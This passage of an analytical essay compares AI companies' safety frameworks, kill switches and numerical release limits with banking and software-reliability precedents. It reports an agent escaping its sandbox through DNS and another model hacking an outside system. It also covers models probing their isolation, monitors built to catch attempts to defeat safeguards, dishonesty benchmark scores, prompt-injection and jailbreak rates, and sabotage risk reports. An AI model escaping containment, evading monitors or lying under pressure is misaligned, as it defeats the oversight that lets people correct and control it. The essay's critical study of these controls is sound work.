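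The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or some program, decides to stop the job. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to the stop itself. Detection was quick enough that a working 35-second stop would have made a large difference, provided that the person reviewing the alert was ready to use it.

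OpenAI already had a rule intended to prevent long reviews. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company pages its safety, security and research teams when a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Credit Suisse should have done. If the September alert was of this kind, the teams overran the limit by about two hours. Even 30 minutes is two-thirds of the time Knight took to lose $460 million, though an AI agent's mistakes won't always grow that fast.

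After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. That was a sensible condition for restarting, but the company chose it after the event. In some long-running sessions, a monitor described by OpenAI can pause the model and prompt the user to look more closely, and the user decides whether the alarm was false and the model can continue. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so this is like letting a trader waive his own limit.

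This kind of stop also halts only work that passes through it. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown procedures, and withdrawing a model that customers rely on has other drawbacks. The stop can also miss work done by outside testers. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) notes that a Meta model in development hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its setup.

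Unlike Knight's router, a capable research model may work out how the stop operates and try to avoid triggering it. OpenAI evidently takes this seriously, since its monitors look for attempts to defeat safeguards. The company's own models also test the isolation by trying to break out. But OpenAI chooses what triggers a stop, runs the monitors and decides when to resume, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

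In August 2026 US lawmakers were working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Rule 15c3-5 is a useful precedent for such a law and also a warning, because it required Knight to have automatic limits but relied on Knight's own reviews and its chief executive's certificate to show that the limits worked. A requirement to trigger the stop regularly in front of an outside observer would have exposed the unconnected $2 million limit before August 1, 2012.

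## Numerical budgets: bank capital rules, Google's error budgets and xAI's limits

Some numerical limits work more gradually than a kill threshold, which either leaves a system running or stops it. Bank regulators raise a bank's capital requirement in steps as its risk model makes more mistakes. Google lets a software team release new features until its service has failed for a set number of minutes. Both methods rely on counting failures that happen fairly often and do limited damage. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted two numerical limits in August 2025 and had dropped both from its published policy by June 2026.

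### Counting a risk model's mistakes

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards that national regulators turn into law. It lets a bank use its own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, as long as the bank keeps comparing the models' estimates with actual results. The Committee's *Internal models approach* describes the test. Each day the bank estimates its one-day value at risk at 99 percent confidence, a loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. It then counts how many days it lost more than that over the last 250 trading days, about a year. The Committee calls each such day an *exception*, and an accurate model should produce two or three.

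A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the bank multiplies the capital requirement its models produce by 1.50. Five to nine exceptions put the model in the amber zone (yellow in older versions of the rules), where the multiplier rises with each exception, from 1.70 to 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the regulator may bar the bank from using the model. If the models produce a requirement of $1 billion, the bank must hold $1.5 billion in the green zone and $1.83 billion after seven exceptions.

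A good model can have an unlucky year and a bad one a lucky year. If each day independently has a chance *p* of an exception, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

*P*(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the resulting probabilities, grouped here by zone.

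| Share of days the model really covers | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone about 11 percent of the time by chance. A model with 98 percent coverage, which has exceptions twice as often as it should, stays in the green zone about 44 percent of the time.

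Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If regulators rejected every model with even one exception, they would reject 92 percent of the accurate ones. If they waited for ten exceptions, they would accept 97 percent of the models with 98 percent coverage. The Committee found no cut-off that kept both errors low, so it uses three zones. In the amber zone, where the evidence is ambiguous, the bank faces a somewhat higher capital requirement and can explain itself before the regulator takes drastic action.

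The same arrangement would help the company whose model scored 46 percent on a weapons test and then 53 percent with better prompts. With a single limit at 50 percent, the engineer's prompt changes decided whether the company could release the model. If the company had instead required extra safeguards between 40 and 60 percent and held the model back only above 60, both scores would have led to the same action. Crossing 40 or 60 would still have consequences, but smaller ones than crossing the single limit.

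### Does the charge deter a bad model?

The Committee set the charges to correct the probable error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98 percent coverage. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model with that coverage understates the risk by about 12 percent, and raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 roughly corrects for this.

However, the bank faces the higher charge only when the test detects the understatement. Weighting the multipliers by the probabilities in the table gives an average of about 1.66 for the 98 percent model and 1.53 for an accurate one. This difference is too small to offset a 12 percent understatement, so a bank with the worse model would hold about 4 percent less capital on average. The multiplier alone therefore doesn't remove the incentive to understate risk, and removing it also depends on the regulator's power to withdraw the model.

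The test is much better at finding large errors. If a model's estimate were half the true value at risk, losses would exceed it on about 12 percent of days, and the bank would typically reach five exceptions in two months.

The method's main strength is that the bank makes the prediction but the market largely determines the result. A bank can't revise yesterday's loss as easily as Silicon Valley Bank revised its assumption about deposits, although JPMorgan's traders did make their losses look smaller by choosing favourable prices. The Committee guards against some evasions. A day with missing data counts as an exception. The bank also counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had without that day's trading, and the higher count applies. It can disregard an exception if it already holds separate capital for the risk that caused the loss,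 that capital exceeds the loss, and the regulator knows and doesn't object.

### Google's error budgets

Google's engineers set a target for how reliably a service should work and treat the permitted shortfall as an *error budget*. A target of 99.9 percent leaves a budget of 0.1 percent, so the service can fail for 43.2 minutes in 30 days.

Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy* shows how a team could enforce such a budget for an imaginary online game. The budget covers the previous four weeks and comes to 40.3 minutes, or 1,000 failed requests out of a million. If the game exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, about eight minutes, the team must write a review of what went wrong and include at least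 one top-priority repair.

In the meantime, the engineers must work on reliability if their own bug or mistake caused the service to exceed its budget. They may keep developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network fault, another team's service (provided that team has frozen its own releases), or failures that affected only traffic the target doesn't cover, such as a deliberate load test. Disputes over the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

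The four-week window moves forward each day, so old failures eventually drop out of it. Suppose the game has no failures in February and then goes down for an hour on March 1. The team can't release a new feature until the end of March, even if it repairs the fault that evening. Such a freeze is severe, and Google Cloud (2018) describes it as a last resort. But changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages in Thurgood's example, so stopping changes removes the main source of further failures. Developers also have a reason to be careful early on, since a reckless release can delay the next several. However, Thurgood's policy is a template and doesn't show how often real teams keep to a freeze when an important launch is due.

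An AI company could use an error budget for failures it can recover from, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. It couldn't use one for pandemics, because even a single failure would be unacceptable. For the worst risks, it has to count something that happens earlier and more often, such as dangerous questions that the model answers in a test.

### What xAI's two numbers measured

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework that applied only to future models it had not begun developing. It promised an update within three months but took six, and in the meantime released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Under the updated framework, published in August, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.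 xAI (2025) kept both limits in a revision dated December 30.

The restricted queries were questions about biology and chemistry that xAI had compiled with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The limit was on how many of them the model answered, regardless of how dangerous each answer was. It is also less strict than it sounds if users can reword a question and try again. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, a user would more likely than not get an answer within 14 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and xAI can close a persistent user's account.

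xAI set no number for hacking. It relied on training its models to refuse, because outside tests had placed them below a human professional.

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, for instance by having it write publicity for a company with something to hide, then asks for its view in a neutral setting and compares the two answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers and answers on subjects where the model has no settled view don't count as lies.

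xAI used this rate as its limit for the risk of losing control of a model. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is a little too strong, since a model that lies readily would be harder to supervise. But a model could score well on MASK and still be able and willing to disable its own monitoring, and no limit in xAI's policy would have caught that. Even as a limit on lying, 1 in 2 is very permissive. MASK's own makers, in *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, call it "only a first step".

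### How the Grok models scored

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

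xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, even though it was well over the limit that xAI had adopted that same month. The company said the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the limit contained no exception for programming models. The explanation may be reasonable, but xAI in effect granted itself a waiver, and the only consequence was criticism on a blog.

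Grok 4.1 barely passed. MASK has about 1,000 questions, so a model whose true rate was 51 percent would score below the 50 percent limit about a quarter of the time. A Basel-style amber zone would have suited such a close result.

Grok 4.1 had a filter that screened users' questions. In testing, it missed 3 percent of the restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry ones. When the testers added text designed to trick it, the filter missed 20 percent and 12 percent. The model itself may have refused some of the questions the filter missed. xAI's policy didn't specify which of these conditions the 1 in 20 limit applied to. The company had also presented its refusal scores for earlier models as covering six languages. It admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that they came from the English questions alone, which outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves.

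Grok 4.20 scored better than Grok 4.1 on xAI's modified honesty test, but worse on two measures for which xAI had set no limit. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it complied with 30 percent of requests to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, compared with 14 percent for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. Attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in the material it read succeeded 33 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. A company can keep to every limit it has set and still release a riskier model if those limits cover only a few of the important risks.

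### From two numbers to an overall judgment

xAI's policy dated June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) no longer includes either limit. The company promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, after estimating the probability and severity of harm and allowing a margin for error. The final decision "reflects an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In 2025 xAI relied mostly on fixed rules and wrote that it planned to add more thresholds, but it now relies mostly on discretion.

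Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the dishonesty rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It also stopped counting an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible when someone has asked for a villain's speech, but xAI didn't also publish the score under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27 percent to 0.67 percent came from the change. Unlike JPMorgan's new model, the new grading didn't end a breach, since Grok 4.20 was already well under the 50 percent limit.

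The later models would probably have met the other limit too. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry questions. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 100 percent for both. These figures come from new question sets, again written by xAI.

The June policy is better than the old one in some respects. It covers manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, and it requires a full assessment at least once a year. Removing the MASK limit is no loss to anyone who thought it meaningless. But readers could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken the old policy, and nobody could tell from the new policy whether a model had broken it. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reports that the model scored below the policy's "safety thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but the public policy doesn't state them. Perhaps xAI keeps them in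 internal documents.

Legislation may unintentionally encourage developers to replace numerical limits with an "overall judgment". California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a violation is easy to prove under a numerical limit but very difficult to prove under an overall judgment. Any company's lawyers would notice this difference, though there is no evidence that it motivated xAI.

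### How specific the other frameworks are

Most companies had never committed to numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

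All twelve companies, including xAI, scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. xAI's low score is fair because neither of its two numerical limits was expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. Other companies set their thresholds at risks that were "severe" or not "acceptable", without giving measurable conditions.

The researchers also found that most companies used discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. Such wording lets a company keep its commitment without taking the action. Most companies also didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

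Several companies judged their models by how much risk they added beyond competitors' models. Grok 4.20 solved 53 percent of a set of hacking challenges, up from 43 percent for Grok 4, but xAI concluded that the new model didn't add substantially to the risk because it was no better than the best models already available.

The scores need some caution, partly because the researchers based their ideal on an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. A company with a different but workable approach could therefore score badly. The researchers also looked for written commitments without judging their quality or whether companies kept them. Still, a policy that combined the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

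### Should the limit apply to risk or to capability?

One remedy would be for companies to state directly how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines the case for doing so. Such a threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

They see several advantages in a risk threshold. It is defined by harm, which is what the public cares about, whereas a test score is only a sign of harm. It lets a company compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it will do the most good. It also makes people more likely to act on a risk estimate and lets the company replace one safeguard with a better one. And the company decides what is acceptable before a particular launch is at stake.

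The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, partly because people can use the same model for many purposes. A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, as the capital and trading limits did at JPMorgan. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much a safeguard may cost, and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make those choices.

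They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model turns a failed biological attack into a successful one. If it expects ten attempts a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to get help, the model without safeguards could raise that chance a hundred times as much, by up to 1 in 1,000. Specialists then judge which laboratory skills would make a model that useful to an attacker, and testers check the model for those skills.

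Working backwards like this reveals assumptions that a capability threshold alone doesn't show. If attackers got past the safeguards 20 percent of the time, as the trick questions did with Grok 4.1's biology filter, the permitted figure would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the threshold would have to be much stricter.

It also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want risk estimates to decide a release on their own. There might be one attempt a year or a hundred, and nobody has the data to tell which. A bank can check its value at risk against 250 days of results. To confirm with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 per year, the AI company would need about 30,000 years without a successful attack. Aircraft disasters are also too rare to check by waiting, but engineers can estimate their likelihood from the failure rates of tested parts. There is no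 similar way to test a would-be terrorist.

Companies have mostly followed the last part of this advice but not the first. They continue to refine their capability thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, added a further set of capability levels in April 2026, according to a later update to its framework announcement. But few companies state the level of risk that their thresholds are meant to prevent, so outsiders can't judge whether a threshold is in the right place.

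## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised to stop developing its models if its safeguards fell behind them, a much stronger commitment than xAI's original one. Like xAI, Anthropic later replaced fixed limits with judgment, and it dropped the promise in February 2026. That November it announced that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, but by then the policy didn't require it to stop development.

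### How the first version worked

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and included a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of a model's weights. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people with modest resources make a biological weapon, it needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need.

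Under this arrangement, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The word "train" matters because a company that only promises not to release a dangerous model can still build it and use it in-house.

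When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching and so start on them early, which is the benefit that the argument from time inconsistency predicts. It had also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that, when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act too.

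| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a written case that a model is far from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry |
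| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave a trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again |

### Lapses in the first year

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also listed where it had fallen short of version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic methods for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the company hadn't designed its tests to provide the promised buffer of six times the computing power between a model and the threshold.

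The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious because better prompts alone can push a score past a limit. Anthropic concluded that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them. But in three of the four cases, it responded at least partly by changing the policy's text. For instance, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

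Version 2.0 also dropped tests chosen in advance and required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Outsiders can check a score against a limit more easily than they can check a written case, so the change was a step towards discretion well before 2026. However, it placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead without stronger safeguards.

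### ASL-3 without proof

Anthropic first used the stricter safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, and the policy required the safeguards unless Anthropic could make a case that the model was safely below the threshold.

The most important new safeguards were *classifiers*, separate models that scan users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had described these filters seven months earlier, in published plans that also included other safeguards. Access controls would vary with the user. A small model would scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would also have a procedure for patching new *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's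 safeguards.

This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic's filter was ready in time, unlike the one in the two-company example, and the company credits the policy with making it develop better filters. A company's praise for its own policy isn't proof. Other developers also strengthened their safeguards in 2025, but several of them had adopted similar frameworks by then, so their example doesn't show that Anthropic would have done the same without one.

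Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet just before it took effect. Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2, issued eight days before the launch, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument has merit, but it doesn't account for a thief posting the weights online, which would let anyone use the model without a filter.

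Seven weeks before the launch, in version 2.1, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. ASL-3 was about to begin, so the tests for ASL-4 would have been due. The company said that dangerous capabilities don't appear in neat groups. The timing of both changes resembles that of JPMorgan's new risk model. Unlike the bank, Anthropic published each change and its reasons on or before the day it took effect, so critics could object at the time.

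### Why Anthropic wanted a different policy

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble telling whether its models had crossed the thresholds, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that a model can guide a novice through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous too, and by the time such a study finished, more powerful models had replaced the ones it tested.

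The AI research threshold was just as hard to apply. A model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher would have triggered further requirements. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this work, but said that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

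When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, precaution makes sense if safeguards are cheap. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do $2 billion of harm on average. If the safeguards cost $20 million, they are worth having as long as there is at least a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If they cost $1 billion because the company has to stop work for months to build them, the chance has to be at least 50 percent. Anthropic could therefore reasonably apply ASL-3 safeguards when it was in doubt, but doubt is a much weaker reason to stop training.

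Anthropic's second reason was that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes SL5, the top level on its security scale, as "currently not possible". SL5 should withstand the most capable state hackers. But the new policy recommends security roughly at SL4 for even the most advanced models it discusses, so RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that the recommended level is out of reach. Anthropic does have a point that a company can't promise to meet a standard nobody has yet defined, but Anthropic itself had left the standard undefined.

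Anthropic also argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic changed the rule in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

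Holden Karnofsky, who had made the case for if-then commitments in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, defended the new version in his own post. Part of his argument is that if a company must stop once it declares a threshold crossed, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model is still below it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers faced a similar choice between selling bonds and changing an assumption. Removing the automatic pause makes an honest assessment easier, but it also removes much of the assessment's purpose, so the argument works only if honesty leads to action in some other way.

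As Karnofsky's 2024 paper pointed out, if-then commitments place little burden on a developer until dangerous models are near. This helps explain why the change came when it did, and it makes the change an example of time inconsistency in a company's own policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to accept a burden that might never arise. By 2026 the models were near, and keeping the promise might have meant giving up its place among the leading developers.

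### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 lists four capability thresholds and two sets of measures for each. Anthropic plans to carry out one set whatever its competitors do. The other contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| If AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
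|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams don't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments | Stop even well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
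| Sabotage work in a way that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems won't do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects and get outside review | Stop top-tier states and the company's own insiders, including its chief executive, from misusing the models |

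Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows, though it doesn't guarantee this. In the other two, its plan is clearly weaker than it thinks the danger requires. A reader of the old policy would have assumed that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't close such a gap, but under the new policy it describes the gap publicly.

The policy requires Anthropic to publish *Risk Reports* every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must describe the evidence about the models' abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose cases in which the safeguards differed from what the previous report described.

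Company experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its models' marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report. The company must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

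This makes the marginal risk argument harder to use, much as Susanne Lohmann's model makes it harder to overrule a central banker. The burden falls on the right people, since the executives have to persuade the board and the trust. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", and the company's own experts draft the report that the board and the trust receive. The two executives also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

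Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic would delay until its own protections were as good. Neither commitment applies if some rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

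Anthropic sets out its concrete goals in a separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it grades itself on them. In February 2026, it aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bug-bounty programme combined, by January 1, 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on October 6, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. Dated, measurable goals still put some pressure on a company. But if Anthropic misses one, it only has to give an explanation, and it promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it can't reach it.

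### Thresholds that moved again

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of the policy four times in its first four and a half months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has new definitions for two of the four thresholds.

In February, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a model crosses it only if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic also added a fixed baseline, suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's latest release can't make a dangerous model look harmless.

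The definition for AI research changed more. Under the February definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The July definition is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company observes or expects progress at double the 2018–2024 rate and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

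In Anthropic's example, if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, it has to triple that rate to double the overall rate of progress. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), into one. If computing power still grows threefold that year, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

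The July version also excludes some cases in which AI contributes a great deal to progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI systems doing research bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic wouldn't count this. It wants the threshold to detect the start of a runaway process in which each generation of AI speeds up the next, and steady progress isn't a sign of that.

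A company that redefines a limit as it approaches it invites suspicion, and Anthropic made this change one week before the cut-off date for its next Risk Report. At Silicon Valley Bank, one telling sign was that every change made the risk look smaller, but Anthropic's changes work in both directions. Requiring a model to replace specialists makes the weapons threshold harder to reach, while lowering the severity to that of COVID-19 makes it easier. Excluding steady progress narrows the research threshold, but counting progress that the company expects widens it. Anthropic relied on that wider wording in November when it declared the threshold met.

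Some changes affected who can check the company. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.0, the February policy, had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all employees with regular clearance. Since July, the company has had to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly edited version. The company had grown quickly and wanted to limit access to sensitive information. But Version 3.0 had relied on all employees with regular clearance to object if the public version left out too much.

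### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a written argument for safety used in place of a list of required controls. The section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, bases its argument on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The report also contains Claude's review of the company's assessment.

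The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the risk ratings got worse in two of the four areas, though neither went above "low". The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic revised its February verdict because it later found a gap in its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the classifiers against biological weapons had been off for eleven months in conversations with contractors, which covered about 133 million exchanges.

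Those classifiers were the central achievement of ASL-3. The contractors were probably less dangerous than the general public, so the gap may have done no harm. But as with Knight Capital's $2 million limit, a control existed and wasn't connected to part of the system. Neither the old policy's fixed requirement nor the first Risk Report had revealed the gap. The reporting rules did at least make Anthropic disclose it once the company knew, and correct an earlier rating in public.

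Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the new code in its main systems. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company didn't yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but it had become less sure of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for the released Mythos 5.

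### What the outside reviewers could see

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In May 2026, it judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). This result is more useful than what the old policy usually produced, because the report gave outsiders a detailed argument to disagree with.

The terms of these reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much better access, including extensive private data, for a later investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But its *Independent Assessment of AI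 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

That is a respectable reason, and in this case it even serves safety. But it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, though METR is more independent. METR got better data than JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which depended on traders for its data, but METR couldn't show most of it to anyone else.

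### A threshold met

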